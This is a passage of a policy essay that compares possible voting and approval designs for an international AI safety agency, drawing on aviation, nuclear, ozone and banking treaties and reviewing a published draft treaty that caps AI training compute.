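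ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of only 69 percent for 2022 to 2024, and 56 percent for accident investigation. States had ten of the programme's activities postponed. According to GlobalSpec's summary of an ICAO manual, more than 70 percent of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences from ICAO standards, so a state's failure to report any was poor evidence that it complied. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records 20 audit activities in 2025. At that rate, each of the 193 members would receive one about every ten years.

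States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. It sets principles, such as separating the regulator from bodies that promote nuclear power, but no common numerical limits. Every three years, members report on their power stations and question one another's reports at a review meeting. They cannot penalize one another, so only embarrassment and the wish to learn from others keep standards from slipping.

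Japan's nuclear regulator was still inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, despite four rounds of peer review. Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have required new plants, and as far as possible old ones, to prevent large radioactive releases. The United States and Russia opposed it. A conference in February 2015 found no consensus and adopted the idea as a non-binding declaration. Any state with many old reactors could in effect keep the binding standard where it was.

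**The ozone layer.** The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires members to cut their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer by at least a scheduled amount, and allows them to cut faster. Gilligan notes that the first 29 states and the European Community accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of CFCs, the main chemicals concerned. A ban on trading the chemicals with non-members made staying out expensive, and a fund helped poorer members comply.

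Members can also tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without asking every parliament to ratify the change. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes a majority of both the developed and the developing countries that vote. The decision then binds every member. The original treaty would only have halved CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s, but members later agreed to a complete phase-out, which developed countries had to finish by 1996.

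In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon after air samples exposed the illegal production. Air samples would not reveal a secret training run, so an AI agency would need to track chips and electricity instead.

A floor can also become weaker while its number stays the same. The Basel Accord of 1988 asked international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. A 2004 revision let large banks calculate the weights with their own models, and the banks had a strong reason to produce low weights because these reduced the capital they had to hold. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators limited how far a bank's own result could fall below that of a standard formula. An AI floor of 1 in 10,000 would have the same weakness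 if each host state let its developers choose how to calculate the risk.

### Five designs for an AI agency

A common floor that every host state applies to its own developers is the design most like the ozone treaty. The United States and China would probably find it the easiest to accept, because they would keep the power to license their own companies. That power is also the design's weakness, since a government that wants a training run to proceed would judge whether the run met the floor. The agency could reduce the problem by prescribing the method of calculation, though this would be harder to draft than the limit, and by publishing each host's reasons and letting other members challenge them.

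Under double approval, a training run would need a licence from both its host state and the agency. The stricter limit would apply, so a lenient host could not lower the standard. But two approvals help only if the reviewers work separately. European regulators relied largely on American work when they first approved the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, they carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

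Double approval carries the greatest risk that the United States or China stays out, because a foreign body could stop a national project. A milder version would let the host's licence stand unless a large majority of members voted to block it within a few days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, but it favours the outside check over the host state. A surprise inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote to stop it within twelve hours. In the invented example, requiring four votes to block a licence would stop any run with a risk above 1 in 1,000.

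A double majority could protect the host states from being outvoted by the other members. Suppose B, D and E host developers, and a stricter limit needs a majority of all members and a majority of hosts, much as the ozone treaty requires majorities of two groups. The members could tighten the limit to 1 in 1,000 with the votes of B and D, but D and E would block 1 in 10,000. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, either could block a stricter limit. That would make them more willing to join, but the limit would be no stricter than the more lenient of the two wanted.

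If members schedule tightening in advance, a deadlock lets the standard tighten instead of holding it in place. Members might start at 1 in 100, move to 1 in 1,000 after three years and to 1 in 10,000 after six, unless four of the five vote to stop. E might sign because it expects safety research to make the later limits easier to meet. Once it signed, it could no longer block a step alone, but it could still leave just before one took effect. Each step also increases what a member could gain by cheating, so by Downs and colleagues' reasoning the penalties would have to rise with the standard.

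The ozone schedule was easier to tighten because companies found substitutes for CFCs. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If safety research hasn't produced what is needed to meet the next step of an AI schedule by its due date, a great power may leave the agreement.

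The last design is to start with a willing group and make newcomers accept its rules. If A, B and C began alone, they would choose 1 in 100,000, and D could join later only by accepting that limit. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups make shallow first agreements but expect the problem to disappear in follow-up agreements, which gives some support to expanding in stages. The governments behind the September 2026 statement could form such a group, but its members would host few frontier runs. The group would have to attract the United States and China with access to markets, chip-making equipment or shared safety testing.

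The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that states will not regard rules as legitimate unless they had some part in shaping them, and that the main nuclear treaties were designed for rivals as well as friends. The willing group could meet part of this objection by inviting China and the United States to the drafting before either commits to joining, but those two states could then weaken the text without having to sign it.

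### A draft that starts with the United States and China

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose compute thresholds for regulation range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Even people who want an agreement therefore differ by up to a factor of 10,000, and need a rule for choosing the threshold.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed published draft, gives the decision to the states that any agreement would need. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup>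 and 10<sup>24</sup>, and require neither for smaller ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks, while the two founding states could also verify compliance themselves. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join but few to have a say in changing the terms, so that the agreement can keep up with the technology.

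They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They expect the two powers together to bring in nearly all other states with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and with sanctions where necessary. The draft also allows the coalition to disrupt superintelligence projects outside it.

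If both founders had to agree to every change, the stricter one could block any increase in the cap, because the agreement starts with a prohibition. But even a fixed cap on computation allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run at 10<sup>24</sup> operations would match one that takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To hold capability steady, the founders would have to lower the cap every year, and the more lenient one could refuse. The draft also restricts research that advances frontier AI, which would slow algorithmic progress if inspectors could enforce it.

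An automatic yearly reduction that takes a vote to stop would deal with the drift better. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its numbers as guesses and suggests that such details might be kept outside the treaty, so that officials could adjust them without ratifying it again.

A council of two is also fragile. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how the commission overseeing the American and Russian nuclear arms treaties decided by consensus. When Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023, the commission had no third member to help the United States outvote it.

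Other proposals spread the power more widely. Scholefield and colleagues would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, and a way to settle disputes. Under their proposal, a core group could adopt the rules first, but the rules should eventually apply to every country.

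Scher and colleagues' council would be quicker to set up than these bodies, and no coalition of smaller states could outvote the countries where most of the risk arises. The other members would have to accept whatever limit the United States and China could agree on. A government as strict as A might still sign, because it faces the risk from American and Chinese training runs whether it joins or not, and as a member it could at least ask for access to the inspection results.
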